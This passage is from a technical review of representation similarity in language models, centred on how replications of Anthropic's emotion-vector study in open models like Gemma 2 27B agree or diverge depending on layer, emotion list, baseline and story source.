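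Huang and colleagues also replaced *T* with random matrices, which mostly failed to steer the models as intended. This shows that not just any vector works, but *T* could still have simply rebuilt the target's vector. A source model with random weights would be a better control.

Even if the map *T* works on new concepts, it tests only the looser standard of equivalence, because it can stretch the space. Restricting *T* to a rotation makes the test stricter, and a rotation can fail to fit a few hundred texts that an unrestricted map would fit perfectly.

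### When equal outputs imply related representations

In theory, some models should be related by linear maps. Suppose two models each give word *y* after text *x* a probability proportional to exp(*h*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)), where *h*(*x*) is the model's final vector for the text and *g*(*y*) is its vector for the word. The log-odds of *y* against a fixed reference word *r* are then *h*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*r*)). If the models assign the same probabilities, they also have the same log-odds.

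Let both models have *d* coordinates, and choose *d* words besides the reference. Write the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*r*) as the rows of a matrix *L* for one model and *L*′ for the other. Equal log-odds mean that

*Lh*(*x*) = *L*′*h*′(*x*), so *h*(*x*) = *L*⁻¹*L*′*h*′(*x*)

for every text. If we can choose words for which both matrices are invertible, which requires the word vectors to vary in every direction, then an invertible linear map relates the two models' final vectors. This result is called linear identifiability.

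The result requires both models to have the same vocabulary and assign the same probabilities to every text, but Llama and Qwen don't split text into the same tokens. It covers only the last vector before the output, not the middle layers where most concept vectors come from. The map between the two models' vectors can also stretch the space, so cosine similarities may differ between the models.

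Two models can give nearly equal probabilities and still represent different things. Suppose each model has two coordinates and three words, one of which is the reference word. The log-odds of the first word against the reference word equal the first coordinate, and those of the second word equal 0.001 times the second coordinate, so the second coordinate barely affects the probabilities. The first coordinate is the same in both models. The second is 1 for questions and −1 for statements in one model, and 1 for long texts and −1 for short ones in the other.

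The log-odds in these two models never differ by more than 0.002, and no word's probability differs by more than 0.0005. But if length is unrelated to whether a text is a question, no linear map can recover one model's second coordinate from the other model. Multiplying that coordinate by 1,000 and dividing its weight by 1,000 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but makes the coordinate account for nearly all the variance. So a small difference in outputs doesn't limit how different the representations can be, unless we also set a minimum for how strongly the outputs depend on each direction.

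When a linear map relates two models, the training procedure can determine how much that map stretches. Shi, Han and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. The second matrix can compensate for any invertible change to the compressed vector. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, none of 48 pairs of training runs matched closely on CKA, distances or neighbours, however much data they had. With weight decay, they matched reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. At those sample sizes, the subspaces spanned by the runs' representations matched with or without it.

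When the researchers trained nonlinear image classifiers without weight decay on 250,000 images, the inputs to the final linear layer had similar neighbours in all 96 pairs of runs. Based on the autoencoder, they had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.

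## A worked case: replicating emotion vectors

Several researchers have used open models to repeat the study of emotion vectors in Claude. Between them they changed the model, the stories, the list of emotions and the extraction settings, so they have tested the study's claims under most of the changes discussed so far.

### The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, published the original study in April 2026. Their emotion vectors came from 205,200 short stories, each about a character who feels one of 171 emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out how they turned the stories into vectors:

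1. Run the model on each story and record the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. Average over the tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the story has usually made the emotion clear.
3. Average over all the stories for each emotion, then subtract the mean of the 171 averages.
4. Run the model on neutral dialogues, find the principal components that explain half of the variance there, and remove them from every emotion vector.

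Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how agitated or calm). In a 1977 study, people rated 45 of the 171 emotions on both scales. The first principal component of Claude's emotion vectors correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. The two components explained about 27 and 14 percent of the variance according to the emotion vector study's figure axes, though one caption gives 26 and 15. The vectors also formed ten clusters that looked like families of emotions, such as joy, anger and fear.

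Step 3 makes each vector depend on which other emotions are on the list. Suppose the average activations for joy and calm are (2, 1) and (2, −1). If these are the only two emotions, their mean is (2, 0), the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. Adding fear at (−4, 0) moves the mean to (0, 0), and the cosine between joy and calm becomes 0.6. The distance between the two vectors is 2 in both cases.

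### The same procedure on Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell followed every disclosed step of the original study, but used the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Anthropic had not released the original stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. Hollowell chose layer 31 of 46 in advance, to match the original depth.

| Claim | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
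|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72, and stable in later layers |
| Second component and arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67, but only with the full emotion list and in later layers |
| Ten families of emotions | found | similar families, but the boundaries shift between clustering seeds |
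| Arrangement stable across layers | from the early-middle layers on | nearly constant in layers 27 to 40, less similar before layer 22 |
| Vectors respond to emotional text | yes | yes for whole passages, but about half of the peak tokens carry no emotional meaning |

The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 45 rated emotions. When Hollowell resampled the emotions, the 95 percent intervals were 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's correlations both fall within these intervals, so Gemma's lower valence correlation is not good evidence that it represents valence less well than Claude does.

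The claim about how much variance the first component explains is absolute, and it held almost exactly in a model from another company. The match is partly due to the design, since both studies used the same emotions and the same kind of story. The match also depends on the layer. In Gemma, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 43.0 percent in layer 10 and was lowest, at about 27 percent, around the layer Hollowell chose.

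The exact membership of the clusters, a relational claim, did worse. K-means, the clustering method in both studies, starts from random cluster centres and can divide the same vectors differently each time. Hollowell ran it on Gemma's vectors with 50 seeds and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean index was 0.686 between pairs of runs and 0.660 between the runs and Claude's published families, so Claude's families differed from Gemma's clusters only slightly more than Gemma's clusters differed from one another.

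Whether a particular grouping survives depends on how close its members are. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987 in Gemma. "Infatuated" had the family that changed most, and its cosine with its nearest neighbour, "aroused", is only 0.548. The joy, anger and fear families matched Claude's best and were also the most stable across seeds.

Hollowell then looked for the tokens that activated each vector most in 47,274 documents outside the story set. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the top token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numerals came from placeholders such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one of the chat datasets. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same placeholder in the same document.

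The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the vectors do find relevant text, but the strongest token is a poor guide to what a vector represents. In the 148 top documents that contained the emotion's own word, the peak fell on that word only nine times. Much of the problem comes from looking at extreme values, since in a separate control, 200 random directions peaked on numerals, symbols, spaces or function words 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors.

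One of Hollowell's additional tests gives less support than it seems to. For every pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two vectors' scores across 831,703 tokens of the held-out text. These correlations matched the cosines between the vectors at 0.907, which Hollowell takes as evidence that the geometry also appears in natural text. But a correlation between scores is a cosine with the covariance of the text's activations as the metric, so if the activations varied equally in every direction, the match would be perfect even on text without emotion. Running the same test on technical manuals would show how much of the 0.907 depends on emotion.

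### Why arousal appears in some studies and not in others

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the arousal result. The study used a public collection of about 211,000 short, human-written texts that other people had labelled with 27 emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. A weighted combination of several components, fitted to the arousal scores, reached 0.87.

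Hollowell tested three possible reasons for the difference. Leaving out the neutral-text correction in step 4 lowered Gemma's arousal correlation only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Using ratings from a word list that Sun and colleagues also used gave a correlation of 0.64. But when Hollowell repeated the principal component analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two-thirds of the sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. A combination of components fitted to the ratings reached 0.89, close to the 0.87 in Llama. The analysis can therefore give either result for Gemma, depending on how many emotions it includes.

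This happens because Gemma's second and third components explain similar amounts of variance, 13.4 and 11.6 percent. Principal component analysis separates them only by this small gap. In a random set of *n* emotions, the two will have a chance covariance of about

*ε* = √(13.4 × 11.6 / *n*),

and a covariance of *ε* turns the two axes within their plane by

½ arctan(2*ε* / (13.4 − 11.6)).

For 27 emotions, *ε* is 2.4 and the axes turn by about 35 degrees. At layer 31, arousal correlates at 0.67 with the second component and 0.75 with the best combination of the second and third, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 with the third alone. A 35-degree turn would change the correlation with the second component to about 0.74 or 0.36, depending on the direction, but would leave the correlation with the best combination at 0.75.

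A claim about the plane is therefore safer than one about the axis. The same is true of the SAE features that span the same plane in different runs. Even with 171 emotions, the same formula implies that a different list of that length would typically rotate the axes by about 23 degrees.

Changing the layer has a similar effect. Hollowell fixed the second component's sign using a set of reference emotions and found that its correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, then stayed positive from layer 27 on. At layer 26, the second and third components together had a correlation of 0.71 with arousal, compared with 0.41 in absolute value for the second alone. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated because it isn't stable across layers and sets of emotions. The original finding might fail the same test, since Sofroniew and colleagues also observed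 that arousal was a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

The experiment with 27 emotions shows that a shorter list can produce the discrepancy, but not that it did so in Llama. Sun and colleagues also used human-written texts, assistant models and the activation at the last token. A quarter of Hollowell's random sets of 27 emotions still gave a correlation of 0.65 or more. Repeating the analysis in Llama with all 171 emotions would show whether the shorter list caused the discrepancy there.

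### Stories from two smaller models

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) kept the list of 171 emotions but changed the models studied and the models that wrote the stories. Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B each wrote nine stories for every emotion, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models on both sets of stories. The first component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.83 in Gemma and 0.76 in Apertus.

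These figures come from the best layer in each model, whereas Claude's 0.81 comes from a single layer. The choice of layer matters a great deal for Gemma 4, where the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply. At layer 28, two-thirds of the way through, it was 0.02 on the stories by Apertus and 0.10 on Gemma's own. Anyone following the original rule for choosing a layer would have concluded that this model's first component is unrelated to valence. The rule would have worked for Apertus, where the correlation was close to zero for most of the first half of the network but at least 0.57 from layer 21 on.

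Van der Ben and colleagues argue that Gemma 4 keeps its valence information after layer 16, because the CKA between any two layers was at least 0.73. That is possible, but CKA can stay high when only a few large directions agree. Valence may have dropped from first to second among the components if some other difference between the stories grew larger. Training a valence probe at layer 28, or checking the other components there, would test this more directly.

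For arousal, the model that wrote the stories mattered more than the model that processed them. On the stories Apertus wrote, the second component's correlation with arousal was at most 0.21 in either model, close to the 0.19 or so that the best of 40 unrelated components would reach by chance with 171 emotions. On the stories Gemma wrote, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma. A short list of emotions can't explain the low values on Apertus's stories, so the texts must matter as well. Noise may also have contributed, since each vector came from nine stories, compared with 1,200 in the Claude study.

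### One pipeline for many models, and several for one model

Jeong used a single pipeline to compare the emotion RDMs of five model families and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Every model processed the same passages, and Jeong took the activation at the last token and subtracted the mean over the 21 emotions. The base and assistant versions of each family correlated at 0.918 to 0.985, so training as an assistant hardly changed the arrangement of the emotions.

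Jeong also tested a sixth family, Gemma 3 1B, whose base version correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own assistant version. Jeong leaves it out of the main claim because its activations were nearly parallel (anisotropy 0.997) and the computation broke down numerically in its deeper layers. These are good reasons to distrust the 0.2, but leaving the model out limits the claim to models whose activations are reasonably spread out.

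An earlier study, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), compared two ways of extracting emotion vectors from the same model. In SmolLM2 1.7B, the mean cosine between emotion vectors was 0.357 when the model wrote the stories itself and 0.665 when it processed prepared passages. Writing gave the lower value in all seven models that allowed the comparison. The choice of layer made an even larger difference. In SmolLM2, the mean cosine was 0.960 a quarter of the way through the network, 0.357 halfway through, and 0.930 at the end.

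Jeong treats a lower mean cosine as better separation between emotions. Even "happy" and "sad" had a positive cosine, 0.322, which Jeong considers a possible sign that small models organise emotions less by valence. But the choice of baseline can produce the same result. Subtracting an average over neutral text, as Jeong did here, leaves in whatever all emotional texts have in common. Suppose this common part has a squared length of 1, and "happy" and "sad" add exactly opposite parts with a squared length of 0.5. Their cosine is then

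(1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33.

Subtracting the mean over the emotions, as in the Claude study, would remove the common part and give a cosine of −1. Noise in the neutral average also adds a common part to every vector. If all the averages were random and equally noisy, the vectors would still have a mean cosine of about 0.5.

Subtracting the mean over the emotions makes the average cosine uninformative instead. The vectors then add up to zero, so if they are equally long, their mean cosine is exactly −1/(*n* − 1), the lowest value possible, which is −0.05 for 21 emotions. In the later study, Jeong chose each model's layer by finding the lowest mean cosine among such vectors. This rule may favour layers where the vectors have similar lengths over those where the emotions are easiest to tell apart.

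These problems affect absolute cosines, so one might hope that the order of the distances is safer. Jeong tested this by comparing two sets of emotion vectors from the same model. Both sets came from stories that the model wrote, but eight settings differed at once:

| Setting | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per emotion | five | one |
| Stories per prompt | ten | one |
| Choice of each token | most probable | random sampling |
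| Maximum story length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Token used | middle of the story | last |
| Layer | middle | the one with the lowest mean cosine |
| Chat formatting | yes | no |
| Baseline | neutral stories | mean over the emotions |

The two RDMs from the same model had a correlation of 0.019 for Mistral 7B and 0.033 for Llama 3.1 8B, while different models under a single pipeline had a mean correlation of 0.834. Which emotions were close to one another therefore depended more on the settings than on the model. An RDM correlation contains no coordinates or directions, and with ranks it doesn't even depend on the size of the distances. This result counts against the rule that relational claims are safe, even though every exact symmetry of the residual stream preserves the RDM correlation.

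The result doesn't show which setting was responsible. Starting from one version and changing the settings one at a time would take eight more runs per model. Changing the baseline alone can reorder cosines, as the example of joy, calm and fear shows, and using distances between the raw averages would avoid that problem. Numerical precision may be a ninth difference, because one version used 8-bit numbers according to the paper's text but 16-bit numbers according to a figure caption.

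Noise could also explain much of the disagreement. As with directions fitted to two datasets, noise limits the expected correlation between two RDMs with the same true distances to about √(*r*₁*r*₂), where each *r* is an RDM's correlation with a fresh repeat of itself. Even if the larger set of stories were free of noise, the smaller set would need an *r* of about 0.001 to bring the correlation down to 0.03. That is extreme but not absurd, since the smaller set had one story per emotion, possibly cut off mid-sentence, and the measurement used only the story's last token. Jeong doesn't report a repeat of that run. If a repeat disagreed with the first run just as badly, the settings would have produced an unreliable measurement rather than a different arrangement of emotions.

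Even when Jeong kept all eight settings fixed and only rounded the model's numbers from 16 to 8 bits, the RDMs had a correlation of just 0.527 in Llama and 0.215 in Mistral. The emotion representations may have changed less than these figures suggest. Rounding can change one word of a story and, as a result, the text after it, so the two sets of vectors probably came from different texts. The low agreement between vectors from reading and writing (0.355 in Llama and 0.091 in Mistral) also can't be attributed to reading versus writing alone, because those pipelines differed in token position, layer and baseline too.

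### How much of the agreement comes from the texts

Models that process the same texts may agree because of the words they contain. Hollowell tested this by replacing Gemma's activations with its static token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. A token has the same embedding in every context, and averaging ignores word order, so this baseline reflects only which tokens the stories contain and what the embeddings encode about them.

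| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and valence ratings | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Second component and arousal ratings | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Variance on the first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity to layer 31's table of cosines | 0.882 | 1 |

Much of the arrangement is therefore present before the model has combined any words, which is consistent with what Sofroniew and colleagues expected, that a simple text-embedding model might reproduce it. The stories avoid naming the emotion, but a story about fear will still contain words for trembling hands and a racing heart. On the held-out documents, the top passages for 16 fear-related vectors had 72 distinct peak tokens out of a possible 320, and Hollowell says these vectors behave like a single detector of racing hearts.

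The layers add to what is already in the embeddings. Valence ratings explain about 23 percent of the variation along the first component of the embeddings and 52 percent at layer 31, and the arousal axis is almost absent from the embeddings. Hollowell cites earlier work on word embeddings that also found valence but not arousal among the leading components. Shuffling the words of each story before extraction would help separate the effect of word choice from that of word order and context. The embedding baseline would stay the same apart from changes at the 50-token cut-off, so any large change at layer 31 would have to come from word order and context.

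Shared texts can also make models look more alike than they are. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both text and images. They used seven sources, including stories from different language models, photographs of faces and generated pictures. The median RSA correlation was 0.95 between different models using the same source, but 0.66 between different sources within the same model.

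Six emotions give only 15 pairs, so both medians are imprecise. Switching from stories to faces is also a larger change than switching between two sets of stories. Still, the order of the results suggests that agreement on shared material overstates how stable the arrangement is. Disgust was closer to happiness and fear closer to anger with one collection of face photographs, but with another, disgust was closer to anger and fear closer to surprise. Jeong gave every model the same passages, so the correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 include any agreement that comes from incidental features of those passages. In Hollowell's comparison, Claude wrote the stories for both studies.

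Other results from Xing and colleagues are harder to attribute to the words or pictures used to extract the vectors. Within one model, text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but adding either kind had a similar effect on how the model interpreted faces. They also fitted a rotation from Ministral 3 to Qwen3-VL using 3,000 general photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. It raised the mean cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same emotion from near zero to 0.47.

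Adding the rotated vectors to Qwen3-VL raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33. The model's own vectors raised it by 4.96, and unrotated ones had almost no effect. This is a stricter test than the one by Huang and colleagues, whose maps could rebuild the target model's own steering vector. The result suggests that the two models share some structure that matters for how they interpret emotion.

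The reason language models share this structure remains unclear. Jeong lists three possible explanations: the training objective may favour it, the models may have learned it from overlapping training data, or it may reflect how people describe emotion in English. Comparing models trained on separate corpora in unrelated languages would help distinguish these explanations.
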